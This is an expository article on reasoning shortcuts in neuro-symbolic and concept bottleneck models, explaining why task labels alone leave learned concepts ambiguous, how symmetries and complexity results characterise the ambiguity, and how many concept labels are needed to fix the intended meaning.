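# How concept labels settle what a model's learned concepts mean, and how many labels that takes

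## Right answers from wrong concepts

Some machine-learning models reach an answer in two stages. The first stage turns an input, such as a photograph of a street, into values for a short list of human-readable properties, such as whether a red light or a pedestrian is present. The second stage works out the answer, such as "stop", from those values alone. Researchers call the properties concepts, the first stage the concept extractor, and the second stage the inference layer. A person can look at the concepts to see what an answer rests on, and can reuse the same extractor for a different task. Both benefits depend on the output named "pedestrian" tracking pedestrians.

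Developers can train such a model with two kinds of label. A task label is the correct final answer for a training example. A concept label is the correct value of one concept for one training example, for instance that a photograph contains a pedestrian. Concept labels cost more because an annotator has to go through the properties of each example one by one, and many models therefore learn only from task labels. The extractor can then learn any concept values that produce the right answers, even if those values are wrong. Concept labels can prevent this, and the practical question is how many are needed.

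### Two kinds of concept-based model

A neuro-symbolic predictor combines a neural concept extractor with an inference layer of logical rules that its developers write in advance. In DeepProbLog, perhaps the best-known such system, the extractor outputs a probability for every combination of concept values, and the inference layer adds up the probabilities of all the combinations that imply a given answer. Training adjusts the extractor to raise the probability of the correct answer. Other systems handle the rules differently. The Semantic Loss turns them into a penalty during training, Logic Tensor Networks replace true and false with degrees of truth, and Abductive Learning works backwards from the task label to concept values that would explain it. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2026), an overview of the field, points out that these differences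 disappear once the extractor is certain of its concepts, because every system then gives an answer that agrees with ordinary logic. A problem that exists at the level of logic will therefore affect them all.

A concept bottleneck model must make its prediction through a layer of named concepts, but it usually learns from data how to get from those concepts to the answer. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) built models that grade knee arthritis from x-rays using 10 clinical concepts, such as bone spurs, and models that identify bird species using 112 attributes, such as wing colour. Trained with concept labels, these models were close in accuracy to ordinary networks. When both stages were trained together, the x-ray model had a slightly smaller error than an ordinary network (a root mean square error of 0.418 against 0.441), while the bird model got 19.9% of photographs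 wrong against 17.5%. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) uses the same arrangement, with detectors for features such as streaks in a skin lesion feeding a second model that predicts melanoma. *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens* (Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) shows that, without concept labels, a model that learns its own rule for getting from concepts to answers can get both the rule and the concepts wrong.

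### The red light and the pedestrian

*Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (Marconato, Vergari and colleagues, 2023) introduces the difficulty with a driving task, which is simplified here. A car has to decide from a camera image whether to stop or go. There are two yes/no concepts, red light and pedestrian, and the car should stop if either is present and go otherwise. Each scene is written as a pair (red light, pedestrian), with 1 for present and 0 for absent.

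Suppose the extractor has swapped the two concepts, so that its red-light output responds to pedestrians and its pedestrian output responds to red lights. Another extractor might have merged them, with a red-light output that responds to either and a pedestrian output that never responds.

| True scene | Correct extractor | Swapped extractor | Merged extractor | Answer in every case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
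| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | go |
| (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (1, 0) | stop |
| (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | stop |
| (1, 1) | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | (1, 0) | stop |

Every row ends in the correct answer, whichever extractor produced the concepts. The four rows cover every possible scene. Even if a training set contained each scene a million times, with no labelling mistakes and a correct traffic rule, the swapped and merged extractors would still get every task label right.

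Training does not favour the correct extractor over the swapped one, because it scores them only on the probability of "stop", which can be the same for both. Suppose the correct extractor gives an image a probability of 0.9 for a red light and 0.2 for a pedestrian, and treat the two as independent. The car may go only if both are absent, which has probability 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08, so "stop" gets 0.92. The swapped extractor gives 0.2 for a red light and 0.9 for a pedestrian, so "stop" again gets 0.92 (own arithmetic, on probabilities from an example by Marconato and colleagues).

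### Candidate meanings and identifiability

A little notation makes the problem precise. Let g stand for the true concept vector of an input, that is, the list of its true concept values, and let α be the map that takes each true vector to the vector the extractor outputs. For a correct extractor α changes nothing. For the swapped one, α(1, 0) = (0, 1) and α(0, 1) = (1, 0). Let β be the inference layer, the function from concept vectors to answers. The model gets every training label right when

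β(α(g)) = β(g) for every g that occurs in the training data.

A candidate meaning is any map α that can be applied to the concepts without changing the rule's answer. The intended meaning is the map that leaves every vector unchanged, so it always qualifies. Any other candidate meaning is a reasoning shortcut. The driving rule allows 26 shortcuts, including the swap and the merger, when α can be any map (own arithmetic).

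The condition covers only the concept vectors that occur in training. If no training image showed a red light and a pedestrian together, α could send (1, 1) to (0, 0) and still fit every training label, and the car would drive on when it first met the combination. This kind of shortcut eventually produces a wrong answer, while the swap never does as long as the rule stays the same.

Concepts are identifiable when the data and the stated assumptions leave only one candidate meaning. Takemura, Inoue and Nishino (2026), in *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning*, treat this as a constraint satisfaction problem, much like checking whether a puzzle has a unique solution. Bortolotti and colleagues, whose models start with nameless concepts, use a weaker standard. They accept any result that matches the true concepts after a reordering and a one-to-one renaming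 of their values, provided that the inference layer undoes the same changes. Such concepts are called identifiable up to those transformations. In the driving task, the rule already refers to the concepts by name, so a swap counts as an error.

An extractor can also mix concepts, for example by splitting its probability evenly between "red light" and "pedestrian" whenever it receives an image of either. The map α then yields probabilities over concept vectors instead of a single vector. Marconato and colleagues give three conditions under which a task that has no single-vector shortcuts has no mixed ones either, so that any model that fits the task labels perfectly has the right concepts. The input must determine the true concepts, the concepts must determine the answer, and mixing two concept vectors that lead to different answers must always make the model less sure of its answer than it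 would be with the surer of the two alone. DeepProbLog and similar models meet the last condition by construction.

### Where the ambiguity comes from

Shortcuts are possible only when the rule gives several concept vectors the same answer. The driving rule gives "stop" for three of its four vectors. If the car instead had to output the number 2 × (red light) + (pedestrian), the four scenes would have four different answers, 0, 1, 2 and 3, and a training set that included all four scenes would rule out every meaning except the intended one. Real tasks tend to have far more combinations of concepts than answers, so some combinations share an answer.

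Right answers from wrong concepts also require an extractor flexible enough to exploit the rule. Marconato and colleagues construct such an extractor. When an image's true concept vector leads to "stop", the network outputs a different vector that also leads to "stop". A network that can represent any function of the image can do this and still fit unlimited task labels perfectly. Changing the method of reasoning does not prevent it. *Neuro-Symbolic Continual Learning* (2023) extends the argument to a range of architectures, at least when the training objective does not measure concept quality.

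Too little training data can make the problem worse, and in that case more data helps. Marconato and colleagues describe a toy task in which a model reads pairs of handwritten digits, one digit at a time, and learns only from their sums. With just two training examples, 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5, the model can read 4 as 3, 5 as 6, 3 as 1 and 2 as 4, and still get both sums right. Adding 5 + 5 = 10 and 5 + 3 = 8 removes every shortcut, because the model must then read 5 correctly, which determines 4 and 3, and 3 determines 2. In the driving example, additional scenes could not remove the shortcut involving the red light and the pedestrian.

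Marconato and colleagues tested in their 2023 paper whether models take these shortcuts when the data is complete. They used two tasks, the parity of three bits and the sum of two digits, and trained on every possible combination. For each of three neuro-symbolic methods, they collected 30 models with a near-perfect fit to the task labels. On the parity task, all of the models had learned a shortcut. On the sums, the share was 96.7%, 82.9% or 100%, depending on the method. *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts* (2026) notes that a network that processes both digits together can output (8, 2) for every pair that adds up to 10, without learning to read digits. When Marconato and colleagues restricted the extractors so that each learned concept could depend on only one true concept, the share fell to zero in both tasks. This restriction is much harder to impose on a street scene than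 on separate digits, because the developers would first have to isolate the pedestrian and the traffic light from the rest of the image.

The same paper also includes results on BDD-OIA, a dataset of real driving footage with 21 concepts and four possible actions. DeepProbLog, trained without concept labels, had an F1 score of 71.4 on the actions and 39.4 on the concepts, where 100 is perfect. Some of that gap reflects how hard the concepts are to recognise. Adding concept labels raised the concept score to 60.5, so the gain of about 21 points is a fairer estimate of what the model missed by training on task labels alone. The errors looked more like the merger than the swap, because for certain actions the model assigned a single concept vector to all the different scenes that called for them. It is hard to say how often this happens outside benchmarks, as Marconato and colleagues acknowledge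 in the 2026 overview.

### What a wrong meaning costs

None of this harms the car at its original task. A developer can accept a shortcut if they only want accurate answers that obey the rule on data like the training data. The shortcut becomes a problem when someone relies on the concepts themselves.

The first harm is to the model's explanations. If a pedestrian steps onto a road where no light is red, the swapped model correctly stops, but its explanation cites a red light. Anyone who later examined the decision would get the wrong reason for the stop.

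The swap can do more harm when the extractor is reused with a new rule. In an example from Marconato and colleagues, developers move the trained extractor into an ambulance and add a rule that lets it cross red lights in an emergency, though it must still stop for people. Suppose a pedestrian is in the road and no light is red. The true vector (red light, pedestrian) is (0, 1), but the swapped extractor outputs (1, 0). The new rule permits the ambulance to cross a red light when no pedestrian is present, so it drives at the pedestrian. At a real red light on an empty road, the same ambulance would wait. The extractor makes the same swap it made in the car, but the swap now changes the decision because the new rule, unlike the old one, treats the two concepts differently.

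Human correction, one of the main reasons to use concept bottleneck models, can backfire in the same way. Koh and colleagues found that replacing mistaken concept values with true ones at test time improved accuracy substantially, but they caution that such edits make sense only if the predicted concepts match the real ones. Suppose the swapped car is at a red light with no pedestrian present. Its extractor outputs (0, 1), and it stops. If a supervisor correctly sees that there is no pedestrian and sets the pedestrian value to 0, the vector becomes (0, 0) and the car runs the light.

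Formal verification has the same problem. Engineers who want to prove that a vehicle always stops when a pedestrian is on the road may use a trained extractor to define "pedestrian" in the proof. With the swapped extractor, which detects red lights in place of pedestrians, they would instead prove that the vehicle always stops when the light is red.

The correct and swapped models have the same test accuracy, so it can't be used to tell them apart. Koh and colleagues estimate how well predicted concepts match true ones from concept accuracy on held-out examples, which requires concept labels. Marconato and colleagues describe a check that doesn't require concept labels: train several models to high accuracy on the task and compare their concepts. If the models fit the task labels perfectly but their concepts differ, at least one has learned a shortcut. Agreement doesn't rule out a shortcut,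 because the models may all have learned the same wrong meaning.

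## Symmetries among the candidate meanings

A developer can look for shortcuts before training any model, because the rule and the training labels determine which candidate meanings are possible. Takemura and colleagues do this by treating the meaning of each network output as an unknown and each training label as a condition on the unknowns. He and Li (2025), in *A learnability analysis on neuro-symbolic learning*, prove that a task is learnable exactly when the constraint problem derived from it has a single solution. If it has several, the concept error that remains with unlimited data depends on how much the solutions differ. These solutions are often, but not always, rearrangements of one another.

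### Meanings as unknowns

Suppose a network reads handwritten digits one at a time and outputs n₀ for images of a 0, n₁ for images of a 1, and so on. A mapping φ gives each output a value, so φ(n₁) = 2 means the system reads every 1 as a 2. A training pair showing a 1 and a 2, with the task label 3 for their sum, becomes the constraint φ(n₁) + φ(n₂) = 3. A mapping is valid if it satisfies every constraint. The valid mappings are the candidate meanings available to an extractor that treats each digit separately. The intended mapping, φ*, gives each output the digit shown in the image.

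Takemura and colleagues focus on one-to-one mappings, in which there are as many outputs as values and each value has its own output. This rules out mergers like the one in the driving task but still allows the swap.

### Three small problems

The first example in the paper has four outputs, the values 0 to 3, and two constraints:

φ(n₀) + φ(n₃) = 3 and φ(n₁) + φ(n₂) = 3.

φ(n₀) can take four values, and each one determines φ(n₃). Two values are then left for φ(n₁), and φ(n₂) takes the other, so there are 4 × 2 = 8 valid one-to-one mappings. Written as (φ(n₀), φ(n₁), φ(n₂), φ(n₃)), they are (0, 1, 2, 3), (0, 2, 1, 3), (1, 0, 3, 2), (1, 3, 0, 2), (2, 0, 3, 1), (2, 3, 0, 1), (3, 1, 2, 0) and (3, 2, 1, 0). The first is the intended mapping and the other seven are shortcuts.

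Another example has three outputs and the values 0, 1 and 2. Each output must be one more than the output before it, counting modulo 3, so that 0 follows 2:

φ(n₁) ≡ φ(n₀) + 1 and φ(n₂) ≡ φ(n₁) + 1 (mod 3).

Once φ(n₀) is known, the rest follows. The valid mappings are (0, 1, 2), (1, 2, 0) and (2, 0, 1).

MNIST-Half, a benchmark that uses only the handwritten digits 0 to 4, has four kinds of training pair: 0 + 0 = 0, 0 + 1 = 1, 2 + 3 = 5 and 2 + 4 = 6. The first two sums force φ(n₀) = 0 and φ(n₁) = 1. If φ(n₂) = a, the other two require φ(n₃) = 5 − a and φ(n₄) = 6 − a. These three values all lie between 0 and 4 only if a is 2, 3 or 4, so the possible mappings are (0, 1, 2, 3, 4), (0, 1, 3, 2, 3) and (0, 1, 4, 1, 2). Only the first uses each value once, so MNIST-Half has one valid one-to-one mapping.

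That uniqueness depends on the one-to-one condition. With the sums alone, a network could classify both 2s and 4s as 3s, and 3s as 2s, and still predict every training label correctly. To rely on the result, a developer has to build the condition into the model or enforce it during training.

### The symmetry group

A permutation σ of the values sends each value to a value and never sends two to the same place. Applied after a mapping φ, it produces a relabelled mapping σ∘φ, in which each output n has the value σ(φ(n)). Let Φ be the set of valid one-to-one mappings. Takemura and colleagues define the symmetry group as

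Aut = {σ : σ∘φ is in Φ for every φ in Φ}.

A symmetry must turn every valid mapping, not just one, into a valid mapping. The identity permutation, which changes nothing, is always a symmetry, and if it is the only one, the group is trivial. The orbit of a mapping is the set of all mappings that the symmetries can turn it into.

In the modulo-3 example, the rotation 0 → 1 → 2 → 0 turns the mapping (0, 1, 2) into (1, 2, 0). Applying it again gives (2, 0, 1), and a third application gives (0, 1, 2) again. The group consists of the identity, this rotation and the rotation applied twice, so all three mappings belong to one orbit.

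The four-output example has a larger group. A permutation preserves the two sums if it keeps the pairs {0, 3} and {1, 2} in place or swaps them. It can also reverse the order within either pair, which gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 permutations. Applied to (0, 1, 2, 3), they produce all eight valid mappings, so this example is also a single orbit (own check).

Both examples have one orbit under Takemura and colleagues' own definition of the group, although they present the two as different mechanisms. They call the rotation "single-orbit" and the four outputs "component-decomposable". The second name comes from a graph that joins two outputs whenever they appear in the same constraint. For the four outputs, this graph has two separate pieces, {n₀, n₃} and {n₁, n₂}, and they attribute the eight mappings to an independent swap in each piece. But two independent swaps would produce only four mappings.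 The other four, such as (1, 0, 3, 2), give the values 0 and 3 to n₁ and n₂ and the values 1 and 2 to n₀ and n₃.

The two cases still differ in practice once one value is known. Every rotation except the identity moves all three values, so knowing that φ*(n₀) = 0 leaves a single mapping. In the four-output example, swapping 1 and 2 leaves 0 and 3 unchanged. Knowing that φ*(n₀) = 0 therefore leaves both (0, 1, 2, 3) and (0, 2, 1, 3), and a second known value is needed to settle n₁ and n₂. Takemura and colleagues are right that each piece needs its own known value here, because some symmetries remain after the first value is known.

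One-to-one mappings also obey a simple counting rule. Two different symmetries always turn a given mapping into two different mappings, because every value occurs somewhere in it. Each orbit is therefore exactly as large as the group, and

number of valid mappings = size of the group × number of orbits

(own derivation). For the three examples this gives 8 = 8 × 1, 3 = 3 × 1 and 1 = 1 × 1.

### The swap test

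The simplest check for shortcuts is to swap two values in a valid mapping and see whether the result is still valid. Takemura and colleagues call a set of constraints discriminative if no such swap turns one valid mapping into another. They prove that every problem with a unique one-to-one meaning passes this test.

Suppose φ* is the only valid mapping, and pick any two values s and t. Since φ* is one-to-one and uses every value, it assigns s to one output and t to another. Swapping s and t therefore gives a different mapping, which is still one-to-one. If it also satisfied the constraints, it would be a second valid mapping, so it must break a constraint. In MNIST-Half, for example, swapping 2 and 3 gives (0, 1, 3, 2, 4). The sum for 2 and 3 is still 5, but the sum for 2 and 4 becomes 7 instead of 6.

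Passing the test does not guarantee a unique mapping. The modulo-3 example has three valid mappings but still passes, because moving from one to another changes all three values and a swap changes only two. Swapping two values in (0, 1, 2) gives (1, 0, 2), (0, 2, 1) or (2, 1, 0), which all count downwards modulo 3 and so are not valid. The same happens from the other two valid mappings.

The test could also cover rotations and longer rearrangements, but it would soon stop saving the developer work. Any two one-to-one mappings differ by exactly one permutation of the values, so testing every permutation is the same as searching for every alternative mapping. Ten digits have only 45 swaps, but 3,628,799 permutations other than the identity (own arithmetic).

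The shape of the constraint graph also does not determine whether a task has shortcuts. The modulo-3 task has a connected graph and has shortcuts, while MNIST-Half has a graph in two pieces and no shortcuts among one-to-one mappings. Takemura and colleagues suspect that connectedness and the strength of the individual constraints both play a part, but they leave open whether the two together would be sufficient.

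### Ambiguity without symmetry

A trivial symmetry group doesn't imply a unique meaning either. A small change to the modulo-3 example shows why (own example). Keep three outputs and the values 0, 1 and 2, but use a single constraint in ordinary arithmetic:

φ(n₁) = φ(n₀) + 1.

The valid one-to-one mappings are (0, 1, 2) and (1, 2, 0). The only permutation that turns the first into the second is the rotation 0 → 1 → 2 → 0. Applied to the second, it gives (2, 0, 1), which is invalid because 0 is not 2 + 1. The rotation is therefore not a symmetry, so the group contains only the identity and each mapping forms its own orbit. The network can still learn the wrong meaning, even though the problem passes the swap test and has no nontrivial symmetry.

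So far one permutation has applied to every output. This makes sense for digits, but concepts such as colour and shape have no values in common. In the preprint *Reasoning Shortcuts and Value Symmetries*, Xu (2026) therefore gives each concept a separate permutation of its values. Xu also studies a different set of solutions, the concept vectors that satisfy a rule or lead to the same answer, and asks which of these vectors the symmetries can turn into one another.

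The benchmark CLE4EVR shows how much the choice of permutations matters. Each scene has two objects, and the rule checks whether they match in colour, shape and material. With the default 2 colours, 3 shapes and 2 materials, 12 combinations satisfy it. There are 24 ways to relabel the values that keep matching objects matched, and they connect all 12 combinations. Applying a single permutation to colours, shapes and materials alike requires numbering the values so that a colour, a shape and a material can share the number 0. When Xu tries this, only the identity and one other permutation remain, and 60 of the 66 pairs of combinations appear to have no symmetry between them. Listing the shapes in a different order changes which two shapes the second permutation exchanges, so the result depends more on the numbering than on the rule.

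Symmetries don't account for every ambiguity, even when each concept has its own permutation. For example, if a model has to multiply two digits and the product is 0, there are 19 possible digit pairs. A symmetry can turn (0, 3) into (0, 7) by exchanging 3 and 7 in the second position. No symmetry can turn (0, 3) into (0, 0), because a permutation that preserves the set of 19 pairs can only exchange values that occur equally often, and in the second position 3 occurs once and 0 occurs ten times. The symmetries therefore split the 19 pairs into orbits of 9, 9 and 1.

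Trained models make both kinds of error. Xu trained models on several digit-arithmetic tasks, with ten runs per task, and found 94 cases in which a model misread the digits but gave the right answer. All 94 involved a product of 0. Symmetries accounted for about 70% of them, and the rest were confusions that no relabelling of values explains. When Xu changed the rule so that 7 took the role of 0, the errors involved 7 instead.

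Whether a symmetry explains an ambiguity also depends on which rearrangements are allowed. In the Kandinsky benchmark, the rule requires two of three objects to share a shape and a colour, while the third has a different shape. The rule accepts 162 combinations, and relabelling values fails to connect 82% of the pairs of these combinations. If the three objects may also change places, the share falls to 45%. Xu argues that the choice between these figures should depend on the model's architecture, since an extractor with a fixed slot for each object can't exchange objects freely.

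The driving task from the previous section has the same feature. Exchanging the two concepts explains why the swapped extractor works, but exchanging "present" and "absent" does not. Neither exchange explains why the merged extractor works, because no exchange of concepts or values that preserves the rule can turn a scene with two hazards into a scene with one.

Symmetry explains almost none of the ambiguity in a full set of driving concepts. Xu examined the rule behind the driving dataset BDD-OIA and found that 812,250 combinations of its 20 independent concepts lead to "stop" and no other action. The only value symmetry flips the concept "follow", which has no effect on any action, so each of these combinations has one symmetric partner among its 812,249 alternatives.

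### The difficulty of checking

Once someone has found a possible shortcut, a developer can confirm it quickly by testing the mapping against each constraint. Showing that no shortcut exists is harder. Takemura and colleagues prove that deciding whether the intended meaning is unique is coNP-complete, which means it is as hard as showing that a logical formula can never be true. Every known method for that problem can take exponentially long in the worst case.

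Takemura and colleagues prove this by translating formulas into concept-learning problems. For each variable in a formula, they create two outputs, one for the variable and one for its negation, and two values, "true" and "false", that only these outputs can use. A one-to-one mapping then assigns true or false to each variable. The intended mapping makes every variable true. A further constraint requires the assignment from any other mapping to satisfy the formula. Every shortcut therefore gives an assignment that satisfies the formula, and if no such assignment exists, the intended meaning is unique.

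Takemura and colleagues add a new variable to the formula and require it to be false. Without it, making every variable true might satisfy the formula, and that solution would coincide with the intended mapping, so no shortcut would represent it. The intended mapping makes the new variable true, so it cannot be a solution, and the number of shortcuts exactly equals the number of solutions. Counting shortcuts is therefore #P-complete, meaning it is as hard as counting all the solutions of a formula, which is at least as hard as finding out whether there are any.

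Looking for symmetries instead doesn't avoid the difficulty. Xu shows that deciding whether a rule given as a compact logical circuit has any symmetry besides the identity is also coNP-hard, though in a slightly weaker sense that allows the reduction to use randomness.

These results concern the worst case, and particular tasks can be much easier. Takemura and colleagues write the constraints as a logic program, exclude the intended mapping, and ask a solver for any other valid one. If the solver proves there is none, the intended meaning is unique, without any need to count. On eight benchmark tasks, listing up to 10,000 mappings took about 0.3 to 0.5 seconds per task.

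### Shortcut counts for eight benchmarks

The tasks come from rsbench, a collection of benchmarks for reasoning shortcuts. The table gives the counts that Takemura and colleagues report, first for all mappings and then for one-to-one mappings only. The counts exclude the intended mapping.

| Task | Outputs | Shortcuts, any mapping | Shortcuts, one-to-one |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-XOR | 2 | 1 | 1 |
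| MNIST-Half | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| MNIST-EvenOdd | 10 | 35 | 1 |
| MNIST-Math | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| BDD-OIA | 21 | at least 10,000 | at least 10,000 |
| SDD-OIA | 21 | at least 10,000 | at least 10,000 |
| CLE4EVR | 8 | at least 10,000 | 5,759 |
| Kandinsky | 8 | at least 10,000 | 3,455 |

The one-to-one condition removes every shortcut in two of the eight tasks, MNIST-Half and MNIST-Math. It considerably reduces their number in MNIST-EvenOdd and removes none in MNIST-XOR. The only shortcut in MNIST-XOR must be swapping 0 and 1, since two values allow only two one-to-one mappings.

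The four MNIST rows are the most reliable, because Takemura and colleagues could write the arithmetic directly as constraints. For the other tasks, they used eight synthetic examples per driving task, four for CLE4EVR and two for Kandinsky. Another training example can remove valid mappings but never add any, so complete training sets may leave fewer shortcuts than the table shows. The solver stopped at 10,000, so the entries of "at least 10,000" are also minimums only for the few examples used, not for the full dataset.

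The Kandinsky count of 3,455 could be too low or too high. Takemura and colleagues reduced the task from 18 concepts to 8 to keep the search manageable, which tends to lower the count, and in the extended version of their paper they call the result a lower bound on the full problem. But the count also uses only two examples, which tends to raise it because two examples impose fewer constraints than a full training set would.

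It is also unclear what some of the mappings stand for. A one-to-one mapping for CLE4EVR needs eight values for its eight outputs, but the default version of the task has ten values of four different kinds. Xu points out that the paper doesn't explain how Takemura and colleagues converted the ten values into eight, and that the public files are not enough to reconstruct the count of 5,759. Xu does not claim that the count is wrong under whatever encoding they used.

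Under any encoding, the symmetry of the values does not account for all of the ambiguity in the reduced Kandinsky task. Including the intended mapping, there are 3,456 valid one-to-one mappings of eight outputs to eight values. If they formed a single orbit, the symmetry group would also have 3,456 members. But the size of any group of permutations of eight values must divide 8! = 40,320, and 3,456 does not, so the mappings fall into at least two orbits (own arithmetic).

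## What a concept label rules out, and how far it reaches

Labeling a training example with its true concepts rules out every candidate meaning that gives the example different concepts, and the developer doesn't have to understand the task's symmetries for this to work. The number of labels a task needs depends partly on its rule but more on the extractor, whose design determines whether a label on one scene also fixes which concepts the model assigns to other scenes.

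### One label, one condition

The map α takes each true concept vector to the vector the extractor outputs, and task labels require only that the two vectors lead to the same answer. Suppose an annotator fully labels a photograph of a red light on an empty road. Its true vector (red light, pedestrian) is (1, 0), and a model that fits the annotation must output (1, 0) as well. In general, a fully labelled example with true vector g adds the condition

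α(g) = g.

In the driving task, this label rules out the swapped extractor, which outputs (0, 1) for the photograph. It doesn't rule out the merged extractor, whose output of (1, 0) matches the label. A label on a scene with both hazards would rule out the merged extractor, which outputs (1, 0) there, but not the swapped one, which correctly outputs (1, 1). A label on a scene with a pedestrian and no red light would rule out both extractors.

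Developers impose the condition by adding a term to the training loss. In *Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning Shortcuts*, Marconato, Teso and Passerini (2023) penalise the squared distance between the predicted and annotated concepts. In *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*, Marconato and colleagues use cross-entropy, which penalises low probability on the annotated values. Both terms reach their minimum only when the extractor puts all its probability on those values. The second paper also covers the case where annotators label only some of the concepts, and α then has to be correct only for those.

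Because α treats all images with the same true concepts alike, the condition applies to a combination of concepts and not to a single photograph. Labelling a second photograph of a red light on an empty road therefore adds no new condition. A real network may need hundreds of photographs before it recognises red lights at night or in the rain, but the counts below leave out that separate problem. In those counts, three labelled examples are three different combinations, with as many photographs of each as the network needs to recognise it.

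### Counting the meanings that remain

How much a set of labels achieves can be worked out exactly in an idealised case. Marconato and colleagues assume that every combination of concepts occurs in training, that no label is wrong, and that the extractor can represent any map α. Let S_y be the set of concept vectors for which the rule gives the answer y, and |S_y| the number of vectors in it. To get the answer right, α must send each vector in S_y to some vector in S_y. That gives |S_y| choices for each of |S_y| vectors, and each choice is independent of the others. Task labels therefore leave

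∏_y |S_y|^|S_y|

candidate meanings, where ∏_y means multiplying over all the answers.

A developer can shrink this number without annotators by adding a decoder, a second network that tries to rebuild the input from the concepts. If the extractor gives two different scenes the same concept vector, the decoder can't know which of them to rebuild. Perfect reconstruction therefore requires α to send different vectors to different vectors. The first vector in S_y still has |S_y| choices, but the next has one fewer, and so on, which leaves

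∏_y |S_y|!

candidate meanings. The mergers are gone, but the swaps are still there, because a decoder can learn a swapped code as easily as the correct one. When Marconato and colleagues trained a small network to predict the parity of three bits and to reconstruct them, it did both and still learned a shortcut.

Reconstructing images also requires more information than reconstructing bits. Two images of a 4 differ in handwriting, so the decoder needs some information about style as well. Marconato and colleagues give the extractor extra outputs for style and assume that these carry no information about the concepts. If they did, the decoder could use them to identify the digit, and reconstruction could succeed despite a merger.

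Now suppose that annotators fully label ν_y of the vectors in S_y. The labelled vectors have no choice left, and the counts become

∏_y |S_y|^(|S_y| − ν_y) without reconstruction, and

∏_y (|S_y| − ν_y)! with it.

A label does slightly more in the second case, where it settles the meaning of its own vector and also rules out that meaning for the others. The last vector for each answer then has only one possible meaning left, so it needs no label.

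The number of labels needed follows from setting each product to 1. Without reconstruction, annotators must label every vector that shares its answer with another. Reconstruction lets them leave out one vector per answer, so the number of labels needed is the number of concept vectors minus the number of answers (own derivation). For the sum of two digits, there are 100 pairs and 19 possible sums. Only the sums 0 and 18 have a single pair, so an unrestricted extractor needs labels for 98 pairs, and one that also reconstructs its input needs 81. With no labels, the unrestricted extractor has about 5 × 10⁷⁸ candidate meanings (own arithmetic).

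Marconato and colleagues conclude that the number of labels needed grows linearly with the number of concept combinations. Each additional yes/no concept doubles the number of combinations, so it also roughly doubles the number of labels needed.

### Mixtures of candidate meanings

The formulas count only deterministic extractors, but an extractor can also mix two candidate meanings, using one with probability λ and the other with probability 1 − λ. If both candidates map a scene to vectors that mean "stop", DeepProbLog gives "stop" a probability of λ + (1 − λ) = 1, the same as for either candidate alone. Two deterministic candidates can therefore produce infinitely many mixed ones.

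Under the conditions described earlier, Marconato and colleagues prove that every perfect fit to the task labels is a mixture of deterministic candidates, because the model can put probability only on vectors that give the right answer. Once concept labels have ruled out all but one candidate, the only remaining perfect fit is that candidate.

Some mixtures of extractors don't fit the task labels. DeepProbLog usually predicts each concept independently, given the image. An even mixture of the correct and swapped extractors should respond to a red light on an empty road with (1, 0) half the time and (0, 1) half the time. But two independent concepts with a probability of 0.5 each would also produce (0, 0) a quarter of the time, which lowers the probability of "stop" to 0.75. Logic Tensor Networks also give this mixture 0.75 under their standard definition of "or". Other mixtures do fit the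 labels. In a scene with both hazards, an extractor that is certain of the red light and gives the pedestrian a probability of 0.5 still always gets "stop" (own examples). Ruling out some mixtures doesn't reduce the number of labels a task needs, because all the deterministic candidates are still possible.

### The red light and the pedestrian again

The driving task has three concept vectors for "stop" and one for "go", which gives 3³ × 1¹ = 27 candidate meanings, made up of the intended one and the 26 shortcuts counted earlier. If different scenes must have different concept vectors, 3! × 1! = 6 candidates remain. The table shows how labels on the "stop" combinations reduce these numbers (my own calculation).

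| "Stop" combinations with full labels | Candidates, any map | Candidates, different scenes kept distinct |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 27 | 6 |
| 1 | 9 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 |

The unrestricted extractor needs all three labels, and the one that keeps scenes distinct needs two. Labeling the empty road with no red light adds no information in either case, because (0, 0) is the only vector that means "go" and the task labels already determine that scene's vector.

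Another design restricts the extractor more tightly. Suppose one output depends only on whether there is a red light and the other only on whether there is a pedestrian, but the developer doesn't know which is which. Both outputs must be 0 when the road is clear, so neither can have "present" and "absent" reversed. That leaves two candidates, the correct extractor and the swapped one. A single label can decide between them if the labelled scene contains exactly one of the two hazards. When both hazards are present, both extractors output (1, 1), so the label can't distinguish them.

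This design also lets a label determine the outputs for combinations missing from the training data. If no training image shows both hazards, an unrestricted extractor can still misclassify (1, 1), even when annotators have labelled every image. If each output depends on only one hazard, a label on a red light alone fixes both outputs, so the extractor classifies (1, 1) correctly the first time that combination appears.

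### Three bits and their parity

The effect of the extractor's design is easier to see in a task with more ambiguity. A model receives three bits and learns only their parity, which is 0 if an even number of them are 1, and 1 otherwise. Four of the eight vectors have parity 0 (000, 011, 101 and 110) and the other four have parity 1. The first two candidate counts in the table below come from Marconato and colleagues, and I calculated the rest of the table.

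| What the extractor can do | Candidates left by task labels | Fully labelled examples needed |
|---|---|---|
| Use any map | 4⁴ × 4⁴ = 65,536 | 8 |
| Send different inputs to different outputs | 4! × 4! = 576 | 6 |
| Read one bit per output, with order and polarity unknown | 24 | 3 |
| Read one bit per output, with order known | 4 | 1 |
| Read every bit with the same network | 1 | 0 |

In the third row, the three outputs must read three different bits, because changing any bit changes the parity and so the model can't ignore one. There are 3! = 6 ways to match outputs to bits. An output can also have the wrong polarity, reporting 0 as 1 and 1 as 0. The parity is still right if two outputs are flipped this way, but not if one or three are. Either no outputs or any two of the three can therefore be flipped, which gives four possibilities and 6 × 4 = 24 candidates in total.

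Labels on 000, 100 and 010 are enough to identify the order of the outputs and any flips. The label on 000 shows which outputs are flipped, leaving six possible orders. The label on 100 shows which output depends on the first bit, leaving two orders, and the label on 010 shows which of those two is correct.

No two labels could do the same. Between any two labelled vectors, each bit either changes or stays the same, so at least two of the three bits must both change or both stay the same. An extractor could swap those two bits, also flipping both if they differ from each other in the labelled vectors, and still reproduce both vectors. Neither swapping two bits nor flipping both changes the parity, so the extractor would also get every parity right.

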